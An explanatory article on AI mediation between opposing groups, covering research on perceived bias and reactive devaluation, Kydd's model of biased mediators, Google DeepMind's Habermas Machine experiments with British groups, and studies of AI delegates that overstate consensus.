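# When Opposing Communities Accept an AI Mediator as Fair

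## What AI mediation is, and what makes a mediator acceptable to both sides

AI mediation is the use of an artificial intelligence system to help two or more disagreeing parties understand each other or reach an agreement, without deciding the matter for them. Most current systems run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Researchers have tried these systems on consumer complaints, public policy and national conflicts. Even if the resulting texts are good, two groups who distrust each other may not let a machine write them. Scholars of human mediation have argued about a version of that problem since at least the 1960s.

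The main difference between a mediator and a judge is that a mediator cannot impose a result, so the parties can reject anything the mediator suggests. An advocate works for one side. A persuader wants a particular person to adopt a particular belief, whereas a mediator can succeed without anyone changing their mind on the substance. *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) counts a mediation as successful to the extent that it contributes to de-escalation, a mutually acceptable agreement or reconciliation under the prevailing conditions. Two sides that still disagree but have stopped fighting would meet this fairly forgiving standard. In practice the roles overlap. The political scientist Andrew Kydd observes in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that human mediators also make proposals, manipulate the agenda, flatter the parties and, if they represent powerful countries,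 offer rewards and threaten punishments.

AI systems do three different jobs in this area. The first is writing group statements. Members of a divided group submit their opinions, and the system drafts a short text that all of them might endorse. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and tried on British discussion groups, works this way. The second is live facilitation, in which the system follows a conversation and steps in with a question, a summary or a suggestion. The third is one-to-one dialogue between a chatbot and a person about a belief, such as a conspiracy theory. Only one party is present, so this is persuasion, and success at it does not show that two rivals would accept the same chatbot between them. But these dialogues do show whether people will listen to a machine that disagrees with them, which mediation also requires.

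A live mediator, unlike one who only drafts text, must judge when to interrupt. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), tested this judgement in a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, using 1,782 recorded disputes in which volunteers played the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. After each exchange, the model rated the need for intervention from one to ten, without knowing how the dispute would end. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in the disputes that collapsed and 3.2 in those that settled. The researchers then asked 106 people to compare one of the model's interventions with one by a novice human, and 71 preferred the model's. However, these people were onlookers with no refund at stake, and they did not know that a machine had written one of the messages. Hale and colleagues caution that their results do not establish whether language models can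 mediate human disputes.

### Legitimacy and trustworthiness

Their experiment measured how good an intervention looks to a stranger. Two other properties matter more for a mediator between hostile communities, and a mediator can have one without the other. Perceived legitimacy is the parties' belief that the mediator and its procedure are entitled to play their role, even when the parties dislike the result. Trustworthiness means that the mediator is in fact fair and reliable, whatever the parties believe.

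A drafting program could invite comments from both communities and then publish a text its operator had already written. If nobody found out, people might see the program as highly legitimate even though it deserved no legitimacy.

Conversely, a mediator can give an accurate warning and not be believed. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, in Spanish, that without a settlement the British would fight. According to Haig's memoirs, which Kydd quotes, Galtieri replied: "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was accurate but achieved nothing. A language model that wrote even-handed summaries would face the same problem if one community thought it was working for the other.

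A survey of participants can therefore establish an AI mediator's legitimacy, but to find out whether it is trustworthy, someone has to compare its output with what the parties said.

### Why a fair mediator may look unfair

The classic evidence that partisans misjudge even-handedness comes from a study of television news. In September 1982, just after Israeli troops had moved into west Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the city's Sabra and Chatila refugee camps. American networks reported at length on Israel's share of the responsibility. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same six segments of this coverage, 36 minutes in all, to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with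 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Both sides tend to see the same even-handed account as biased against them, which psychologists now call the hostile media effect.

Partisans seem to disagree about bias for two reasons. First, they disagree about what fairness would require, because someone who thinks the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find a balanced account slanted. Second, they report having seen different programmes. The pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. The two camps still disagreed about bias after the researchers statistically removed this difference in perceived content, so each mechanism contributes separately.

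Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was, and the neutral students' average of 3.8 was closer to the pro-Israeli view, although the better-informed neutrals were midway between the two sides. The effect also depends on an active dispute. When the same researchers showed students articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few of the students still cared.

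Within each camp, the students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. This is discouraging for a would-be mediator, because those are presumably the people a dialogue project would most like to recruit. Vallone and colleagues warned that even the most impartial mediators are apt to face similar accusations of bias.

A second line of research concerns reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because the other side is thought to have made it. Lee Ross, of the same Stanford group, and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in the late 1980s, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) later treated it as a barrier to settling disputes. In an early experiment, Stillinger and co-workers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Of those told that President Reagan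 had proposed it, 90% thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The unnamed analysts come nearest to a third party, and the plan's favorable ratings were only ten percentage points lower when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to the respondents' own president.

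Some suspicion of this kind is reasonable. Gorbachev was unlikely to offer a plan he thought bad for the Soviet Union, so his name is some evidence about a proposal whose consequences are hard to work out. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, weakened the simple form of this defence by using real documents from a conflict their participants knew well. Israeli Jews judged an actual Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a further study, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

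Political leaning within the communities also mattered. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, Arab respondents and Jewish "hawks" each tended to think it favoured the opposing side, while Jewish "doves" did not. So people can view a proposal less favourably when it comes from political opponents within their own community.

Even the other side's consent can make a proposal less appealing. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered. They rated the concession higher if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it than if it said that they had accepted it. This is a problem for joint statements, whose main appeal is that the other side has agreed to them. A language model that writes a proposal belongs to neither community, but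 its developer has a country and sometimes a political reputation. Only experiments can show whether people react to those facts as they do to the name of a rival government.

Research on procedural justice is more encouraging. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker put volunteers through simulated legal disputes. In some, each side's representative gathered and presented that side's evidence; in others, an investigator working for the judge did this for both sides. Participants generally thought the first arrangement was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let someone else decide a dispute if they keep some control over the process. Tom Tyler later interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that their view of these authorities' legitimacy depended heavily on whether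 they felt fairly treated and listened to, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

This research predicts that people can still accept a mediator after a disappointing outcome if they had their say first. An AI system should do well by that standard because it can take in comments from thousands of people. But the listener in this research was a human with some authority, and people may not feel heard by a program.

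In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had set their workload still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did. This suggests, uncomfortably, that the imaginary drafting program that collects comments and ignores them might also seem fair, at least until somebody exposed it.

### Must a mediator be neutral?

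The traditional view is that a mediator must be impartial. Oran Young argued in 1967 that a third party has a meaningful role only if the parties perceive it as impartial, with nothing to gain from helping either of them. Haig, who admitted that his sympathies lay with the British, wrote that an honest broker must above all be neutral. Saadia Touval disputed this view in 1975, arguing that mediators usually have interests of their own and that parties accept them anyway because a mediator with influence over the opponent is useful.

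Touval's mediators succeed through leverage. Kydd extended the argument to mediators who have no leverage and can only provide information, and concluded that they need a bias too, even though their role seemed to suit a neutral mediator.

In Kydd's argument, country A is content to keep something that country B wants. A does not know whether B is willing to fight for it. A can offer B a concession, but any concession leaves A with less, and too small an offer may lead to war. The mediator has some information about B's intentions and talks to A before A makes its offer. Kydd calls a mediator neutral if they do not care how A and B divide the prize and only want to avoid a conflict.

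If A believes that B will fight, it offers more, and a bigger offer makes war less likely whatever B's real intentions are. A neutral mediator therefore always has a reason to say "B will fight". A can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

Now suppose the mediator shares A's interests to some degree. This mediator doesn't want A to make needless concessions, and so would tell A if B were bluffing. A therefore has reason to believe the mediator's warning that B will fight.

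Kydd's illustrative numbers show how strong the temptation is. A holds 60% of the prize and would have a 40% chance of winning a war. The mediator's information is right 60% of the time. If A takes the mediator at its word, the equations give these results:

| What the mediator has learned | What it tells A | Share that A offers B | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | The truth | 50% | 20% |
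| B probably won't fight | "B will fight" | 58% | 3% |
| B probably will fight | The truth | 58% | 5% |
| B probably will fight | "B won't fight" | 50% | 30% |

The variable *b* measures how much the mediator cares about A's share, where 0 is neutral and 1 means it cares as much as A does. A settlement that leaves A with share *x* is worth *bx* to the mediator. A conflict is worth 0.4*b* − 0.3, where 0.4 is A's chance of winning and 0.3 is the mediator's loss from the conflict. When the mediator has learned that B probably won't fight, telling the truth is worth 0.48*b* − 0.06 on average and lying is worth about 0.416*b* − 0.01. A neutral mediator therefore does better by lying, and telling the truth is better only if *b* exceeds about 0.78.

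There is also an upper limit of about 1.38. Above it, the mediator dislikes concessions so much that it would hide a real danger from A. So in this example, a credible mediator cares about A's share roughly as much as A does.

Kydd's favourite example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. Russia had long sided with Serbia. Russian officials told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. The statistical support is indirect. Christopher Gelpi found that in crises between 1918 and 1988, challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator, as the model predicts, but many of those mediators were great powers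 that could have pressured their allies.

Kydd's model concerns one task, passing on private information about an opponent's resolve. A language model that drafts a statement from opinions everyone can read has much less opportunity to lie. One that carried confidential messages between two delegations would face Kydd's problem if the parties suspected that its developers had trained it to put agreement above everything else.

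Bias makes a mediator more credible when it favours the listener. The same mediator loses credibility when it gives the other party the same kind of warning, so Kydd's result supports giving each side a messenger it believes more than it supports using one mediator whom both accept.

By 2003, economists had designed mediators that follow a fixed rule and, in their models, can get honest information from both sides. Such a mediator must sometimes allow a conflict it could have prevented, because otherwise each side would exaggerate its resolve. Kydd objected in a footnote that this mediator is "really an automaton", and that no real diplomat who wanted peace would stick to the rule. A computer program might stick to it, but the parties would still have to believe that nobody could change the program partway through, so they would need to trust whoever runs it.

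Peacebuilders in Central America challenged neutrality in a different way. *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (Wehr and Lederach, 1991) studies the talks between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and the Indian leaders of its Atlantic coast, whose armed conflict had begun in 1981. It contrasts the "outsider-neutral", a third party with no connection to the dispute, with the "insider-partial", who comes from within the conflict. The insider-partial mediator's legitimacy comes from *confianza*, a relationship of personal trust with the parties that exists before the talks and continues after them. *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes* (Roepstorff and Bernhard, 2013) likewise describes this closeness as an asset, which contrasts sharply with the ideal taught in Western professional training.

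Wehr and Lederach recommend teams that combine insiders' knowledge with outsiders' detachment. Their evidence comes from a single country, and Lederach was closely involved there. Mehuron (1991), in *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace*, reports that he was the only foreigner on the 1988 mediation team. The insider-partial is a poor fit for present AI systems, because a chatbot does not have to live in the community afterwards. The nearest equivalent might be a team in which trusted local people use the software and answer for what it produces.

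Most developers aim for the outsider-neutral instead. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral AI answer as one with "maximum equal approval" from the two sides of an issue. They argue that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides, and they cite Kydd for this, which is a little odd given Kydd's conclusion. They concede in a footnote that insider-partial mediators can be effective, and suggest that future work consider an AI that is openly aligned with one view but still broadly trusted.

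Theory alone is not enough to decide between these positions, because nearly all of it concerns human mediators. The open questions for any particular AI system are whether people from both sides would take part in a process it runs, whether both sides judge its output to be fair, and whether knowing who made the system changes either answer.

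## The Habermas Machine: group statements written by a Google DeepMind model for British groups

Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding by exchanging reasons. However, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British groups whose members never exchanged reasons directly. Each member wrote privately to the system, which replied with a text for the whole group. Human mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party separately and then proposes something all of them might accept.

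### The 2022 predecessor

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the Habermas Machine that had most of the same parts. The researchers trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to write consensus statements. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways, then rated how much they agreed with the model's drafts from one to seven. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given draft. The finished system wrote 16 drafts, predicted every member's agreement with each, and showed the group the draft with the best overall score.

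"Best overall" can mean different things. Let *u*ᵢ be the predicted agreement of member *i* in a group of *n* people. The utilitarian rule picks the draft with the highest average:

*W* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

The Rawlsian rule takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. It considers only the least satisfied member:

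*W* = min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ)

Both are special cases of one formula, in which α stands for the degree of aversion to inequality:

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian rule, and the formula approaches the Rawlsian rule as α grows without limit. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

Suppose three members would give one draft scores of 7, 6 and 2, and another draft scores of 5, 4 and 4. The averages are 5 and about 4.3, so the utilitarian rule picks the first draft. The lowest scores are 2 and 4, so the Rawlsian rule picks the second.

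In the experiment, switching between selection rules did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest rating in a group. Bakker and colleagues point out that the utilitarian drafts had already raised the lowest rating above that of the comparison models. Sixteen drafts from one model may also be too similar for the selection rule to matter much.

In another test, the researchers silently left out the opinions of one or two members when the model wrote some of the drafts. Those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the members whose opinions the model had used. So the model, unlike the imaginary program that collects comments and ignores them, did use what people wrote. However, the omitted members rated the *quality* of the text about as highly as everyone else did, so a fluent statement can apparently impress someone whose opinion wasn't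 used to write it.

### From opinions to a final vote

The 2024 version usually worked with groups of five, who got through three questions in about an hour. For each question the procedure ran as follows:

1. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla, which the researchers had trained further on highly rated statements, read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate group statements.
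3. A smaller reward model predicted, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes, held a simulated election and kept the winner. It repeated this process to produce several statements.
5. The members rated and ranked those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favourite.
6. Each member wrote a private critique of the favourite.
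7. The system generated revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the favourite, again using a simulated election. The members ranked the results.
8. In a final vote, the members chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The simulated election therefore decides what the members get to see, and their real votes decide among those texts.

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain why the researchers replaced scores with rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. With rankings, everyone's vote has the same weight.

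The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories. Near-identical statements do not split the vote, which is useful when a single model has written all of them.

In an invented example, five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model generates three statements. Statement A supports lowering it for all elections, B supports starting with local elections only, and C supports keeping it at 18. Two members rank A over B over C, one ranks B over A over C, and two rank C over B over A.

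| Contest | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 to 2 | B |
| B against C | 3 to 2 | B |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | A |

B wins, although only one member put it first. It is nobody's last choice.

Now suppose that the model never generates B. The members have the same preferences as before and every vote still counts equally, but A beats C by 3 to 2, so the two opponents of a lower voting age end up with the statement they like least. Whoever controls the list of candidate statements can therefore influence the result of a fair vote without changing any ballots. The members would probably not notice, since they have no way of knowing that the list could have included B.

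A wrong prediction can have the same effect as a missing candidate. If the reward model wrongly predicted that the member in the middle would rank A first, B second and C third, A would beat B by 3 to 2 and win the election.

The critiques partly remedy both problems. The two opponents could reply that they would accept a trial in local elections, which could lead the system to generate B. But the same model writes the second list, and at least one member of the group would have to think of the compromise and ask for it.

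### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people, and the researchers collected the data in 2023. Participants discussed questions about British public policy, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training, and a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. The other members saw one statement from each source, with no critique stage, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words versus 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

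This is a fairly narrow win over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the system would compare with professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale, since the system took seconds to do a task that took people several minutes.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. These judges rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising, which are arguably the most important questions for a mediator. Readers can easily miss this null result because the article's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

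The critique stage improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked a text more because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran 50 further groups. Their members wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups preferred the statements that drew on the critiques. This is good evidence that the system made use of feedback, and it goes beyond asking people whether they felt heard.

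#### Did groups become less divided?

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across the main experiments, the average score rose by about eight points. Davis (2024) explained in *AI mediation tool may help reduce culture war rifts, say researchers* that this is equivalent to only four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

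In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so exposure to other views is not enough to explain the effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence under human mediators in rounds where their statement had beaten the machine's, so the quality of the statement may matter more than who or what wrote it.

Participants' own accounts are consistent with modest influence. In 30% of rounds they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they reported no change. In two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Tessler and colleagues add in the 2026 paper that participants usually felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though participants could only report pressure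 they noticed.

#### How much weight did minorities get?

To estimate how far the minority's opinions had shifted the group statement, the researchers used a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers. They used these numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, almost exactly their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. According to the researchers, this happened because the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the minority.

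The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the position its writer reported. Minority views had weight in the text, but the majority still grew more often, in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, told Davis that the system broadly respects the majority while trying to write something that "doesn't make the minority feel deeply disenfranchised". Whether a minority is actually disenfranchised depends on what people do with the statement.

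#### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants had come from an online crowdsourcing platform. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Every group discussed the same nine questions.

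Agreement rose as it had before. There was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The evidence was weaker for shifts toward encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero carbon emissions.

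Opinion on Brexit did not move, though any mediator would probably have struggled to change it. Tessler said at a public event in February 2025 that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

### Did people know who had written the statements?

Participants knew that an algorithm generated the group statements, so the high ratings do not depend on people mistaking the machine for a person. However, Tessler and colleagues do not say in the article whether the two texts in the comparison with human mediators were labeled, or whether participants learned that Google DeepMind had built the system. No experiment varied the developer's name, so the results cannot show whether it would have mattered.

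The missing detail about labels affects how to read the 56% result. If the texts had no labels, people preferred the machine's writing, but if labels showed which texts the machine wrote, some people may have preferred the idea of a machine with no stake in the argument.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raised this problem in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM). He argues that people who think of AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically, and calls for research on whether people judge identical texts differently depending on whether they come from a human or a machine. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025), a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants' trust may rest on misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method, according to a summary by the research group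 MINT Lab.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues mostly address the opposite worry, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it performs well. They suggest explaining how the system works, letting participants correct its predictions and publishing comparisons with human mediators. These are sensible responses to distrust, but they would not show whether the British groups had trusted the system too much. The paper also does not report the labelling experiment that Sætra wanted.

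Other research has found evidence of an AI penalty, meaning that people are less willing to take part, or give lower ratings, when they hear that AI will do a task a person could do. Some people may well see AI as neutral while others distrust it, or the same people may do both at different stages. An experiment that recruits only people who agree to take part leaves out anyone who would never sign up for an AI-run discussion.

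### Objections and replies

#### Feelings between the members

Sætra also objects that the experiments measured agreement with statements and positions, not whether members came to respect or trust one another. He thinks a group might agree on wording while its underlying tensions remain. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, similarly told Davis that participants have no chance to explain their feelings, and so no chance to develop empathy with those who disagree. She added that mediation within a continuing relationship is sometimes about teaching people how to behave toward each other.

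Tessler and colleagues largely concede this in the 2026 paper. They agree that private, anonymous participation loses much of what builds trust, and that conflict resolution may depend on trust more than a business or political negotiation over a document does. They respond that privacy also protects people from social pressure and may make them more candid. They also argue that face-to-face meetings exclude almost everyone a policy affects, so including many more people might be worth the loss. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. At the 2025 event, according to The GovLab, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion.

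This trade seems reasonable for a national consultation on pensions. It is much less attractive for two communities that must keep living next to each other, where building mutual trust may be the main purpose of mediation.

#### Values in the design

The political theorist Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the developers treat efficiency, fairness and scalability as neutral standards when each reflects a view of what democracy is for. A process that is faster because participants don't argue with each other saves time by removing part of the deliberation. The developers also set the agenda with the help of a language model, which generated questions from examples the researchers had written. The researchers then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The examples ranged from horoscopes to corporate taxes, but Palomo Hernández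 observes that they did not include the regulation of large technology companies.

He also asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that the research serves as marketing for socially useful AI, which could weaken the demand for regulation. The experiments cannot show what the company's motives were. The people who evaluated the system worked for the company that built it, but they registered their main analyses in advance and published the questions and the participants' data, so outsiders can check much of the work.

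Part of his criticism of the fairness standard applies better to the 2022 version. He calls the system utilitarian because it maximises the group's average predicted agreement, but the 2024 version uses ranked votes. The objection to the agenda is easy to address because, as he acknowledges, participants could choose their own questions. In a real conflict they would presumably insist on doing so.

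His objection to compulsory agreement is harder to answer. In his reading, the system has failed if it does not produce an agreed statement, whereas Habermas treats continuing disagreement as a normal result of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. In their 2026 reply, they add that "common ground" can include a text that records agreement on one point and disagreement on another. In principle, the system could generate such a text and members could vote for it. But the researchers trained the system on statements that people rated highly, and an honest record of deadlock may not be very popular.

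#### Unequal stakes

Equal votes are not obviously fair when a decision affects some members much more than others. Garson worried that some minorities would be too small to influence a statement that affected them disproportionately. Spang and Coeckelbergh raised a similar concern in an e-letter to *Science* titled *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*.

The 2026 paper notes that a designer could change the counting rule to amplify a minority. If the two opponents in the voting-age example each had two votes, C would beat both A and B by 4 to 3, and the compromise would lose. This change would be technically simple but politically awkward, because someone would have to decide whose stake was large enough to deserve extra votes, and rival communities would very likely disagree about that too.

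#### Finding agreement or manufacturing it

A system that rewards endorsement might find a position that members already share, or it might persuade them to adopt one. The experiments offer some evidence against persuasion. In the main groups, members who saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move toward the majority. In the citizens' assembly, how far a group moved toward "yes" was not statistically significantly related to how far the machine's statements leaned that way.

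That second result deserves some caution because the estimated relationship was positive and the test may have been too weak to detect a modest effect. The test also relied on the same rough measure of a text's position, which would miss persuasion through emphasis or choice of words. The members who endorsed the final statement most strongly also moved furthest toward the views of the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as a good statement allowing people to shift, but a critic could argue that the text persuaded them.

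Even a statement that reflects real agreement can mislead outsiders. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify an action the group never approved. Publishing the votes and dissenting critiques with the statement would make such misuse harder.

### Checking the parts separately

The system writes, predicts and counts in separate steps, so reviewers can inspect each step for unfairness. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues discusses the steps in turn.

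The 2024 system had no mechanism to ensure a representative list of candidate statements, only a rule against presenting exactly the same candidate twice. The researchers now think the candidates should, on average, reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while including different compromises and framings. They suggest using their measure of a text's position to check the whole list. This would help with a list that leaned heavily toward one side, but a new compromise might not fit on a line between "yes" and "no". In the voting-age example, a simpler safeguard would be to show members the full list and let them add to it.

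The reward model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Proposed remedies include showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when the model is uncertain. More varied training data should also help. A larger general-purpose model would not necessarily solve the problem, since the old Chinchilla system, with its specialised training, performed better than Google's much newer Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone.

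The counting rule is the easiest part to audit because anyone with the rankings can repeat the count. Tessler and colleagues discuss counting methods that are less sensitive to a few wrong predictions, which would make it less likely that an error about one member changes the winning statement.

It is hard to check whether a statement written for a thousand people represents their opinions faithfully or includes some that the model invented. The 2026 paper proposes dividing the thousand into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the tables into clusters and the clusters into one group. People could inspect the text at every level. However, a community with three members at each table would always be in the minority, and its position might become less visible with each round of combination.

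### Letting AI representatives deliberate

All of these procedures still require people to read, write and vote. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) instead tested a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. It can then join discussions while the user is away, contribute an opinion and rank the proposed statements. The site combines these rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. But any agent can add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing, so no single central model controls the list.

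When the researchers wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. The agents represented their users unreliably. Opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic, although only 33 opinions were based on interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". More detailed records of users' views did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default ideas were influencing the opinions.

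Users can correct anything their agents write, but few do. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, eight revised one. Nobody knows how many of the others were satisfied and how many had not looked.

The site's data also showed a tension between statements that everyone recognises and statements that someone could act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two other language models as judges. The site's own method did best at representing the agents' views, but scored only about two out of five for being specific enough to implement. Adding an instruction to be specific made the statements more practical but generally less representative. A mediator that optimises for approval would face the same tension, because vague sentences are easier to approve. The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine raises the related risk of "short, bland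 statements" in very large groups.

If simulated people also agree too easily, AI representatives could report agreement that their users do not share. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this by replaying 100 real group discussions with AI agents. The groups discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, and each agent was given the answer that one human participant had held beforehand. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups using the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% using its reasoning mode.

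Agreement did not reliably mean that the groups had found the right answer. When the researcher replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups unanimously chose a wrong answer. This doesn't show that AI delegates always exaggerate consensus, because a logic puzzle differs greatly from a territorial dispute, and Shao reports too little agreement on a subjective task. The safer conclusion is that simulated agreement is poor evidence of what the people themselves would accept.

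Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, object on principle to substituting AI for people in deliberation. They argue that people gain empathy and reconsider their preferences by taking part, so AI should help them deliberate rather than do it for them. This seems particularly persuasive for hostile communities, because software delegates could agree on a text overnight without the people on each side having any contact with each other.

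### From recruited strangers to organised communities

The British experiments show that people will let a machine draft a statement for them, and that many will endorse it even when they started on different sides. It is much less clear how far this applies to organised communities that distrust each other.

The groups were not very polarised. In the main 2024 experiments, 23% of rounds began with no disagreement about the basic position. The participants were mostly strangers on a crowdsourcing platform who had been assigned to a group for an hour. They had no history of harming one another and knew nothing of the other members' reputations. They had little reason to discount a proposal because it came from an opponent, a bias known as reactive devaluation, when an algorithm had written the text and the "other side" was two anonymous people with different views on a topic such as speed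 limits.

The citizens' assembly improves on this only in that its members resembled the British population, which makes the results more relevant to a British consultation. They were not delegates from rival camps, who would have to defend the text to people who had not taken part. A negotiator who brings home a fair compromise may be accused of surrender, in which case the negotiator's own high rating of the text is of little use.

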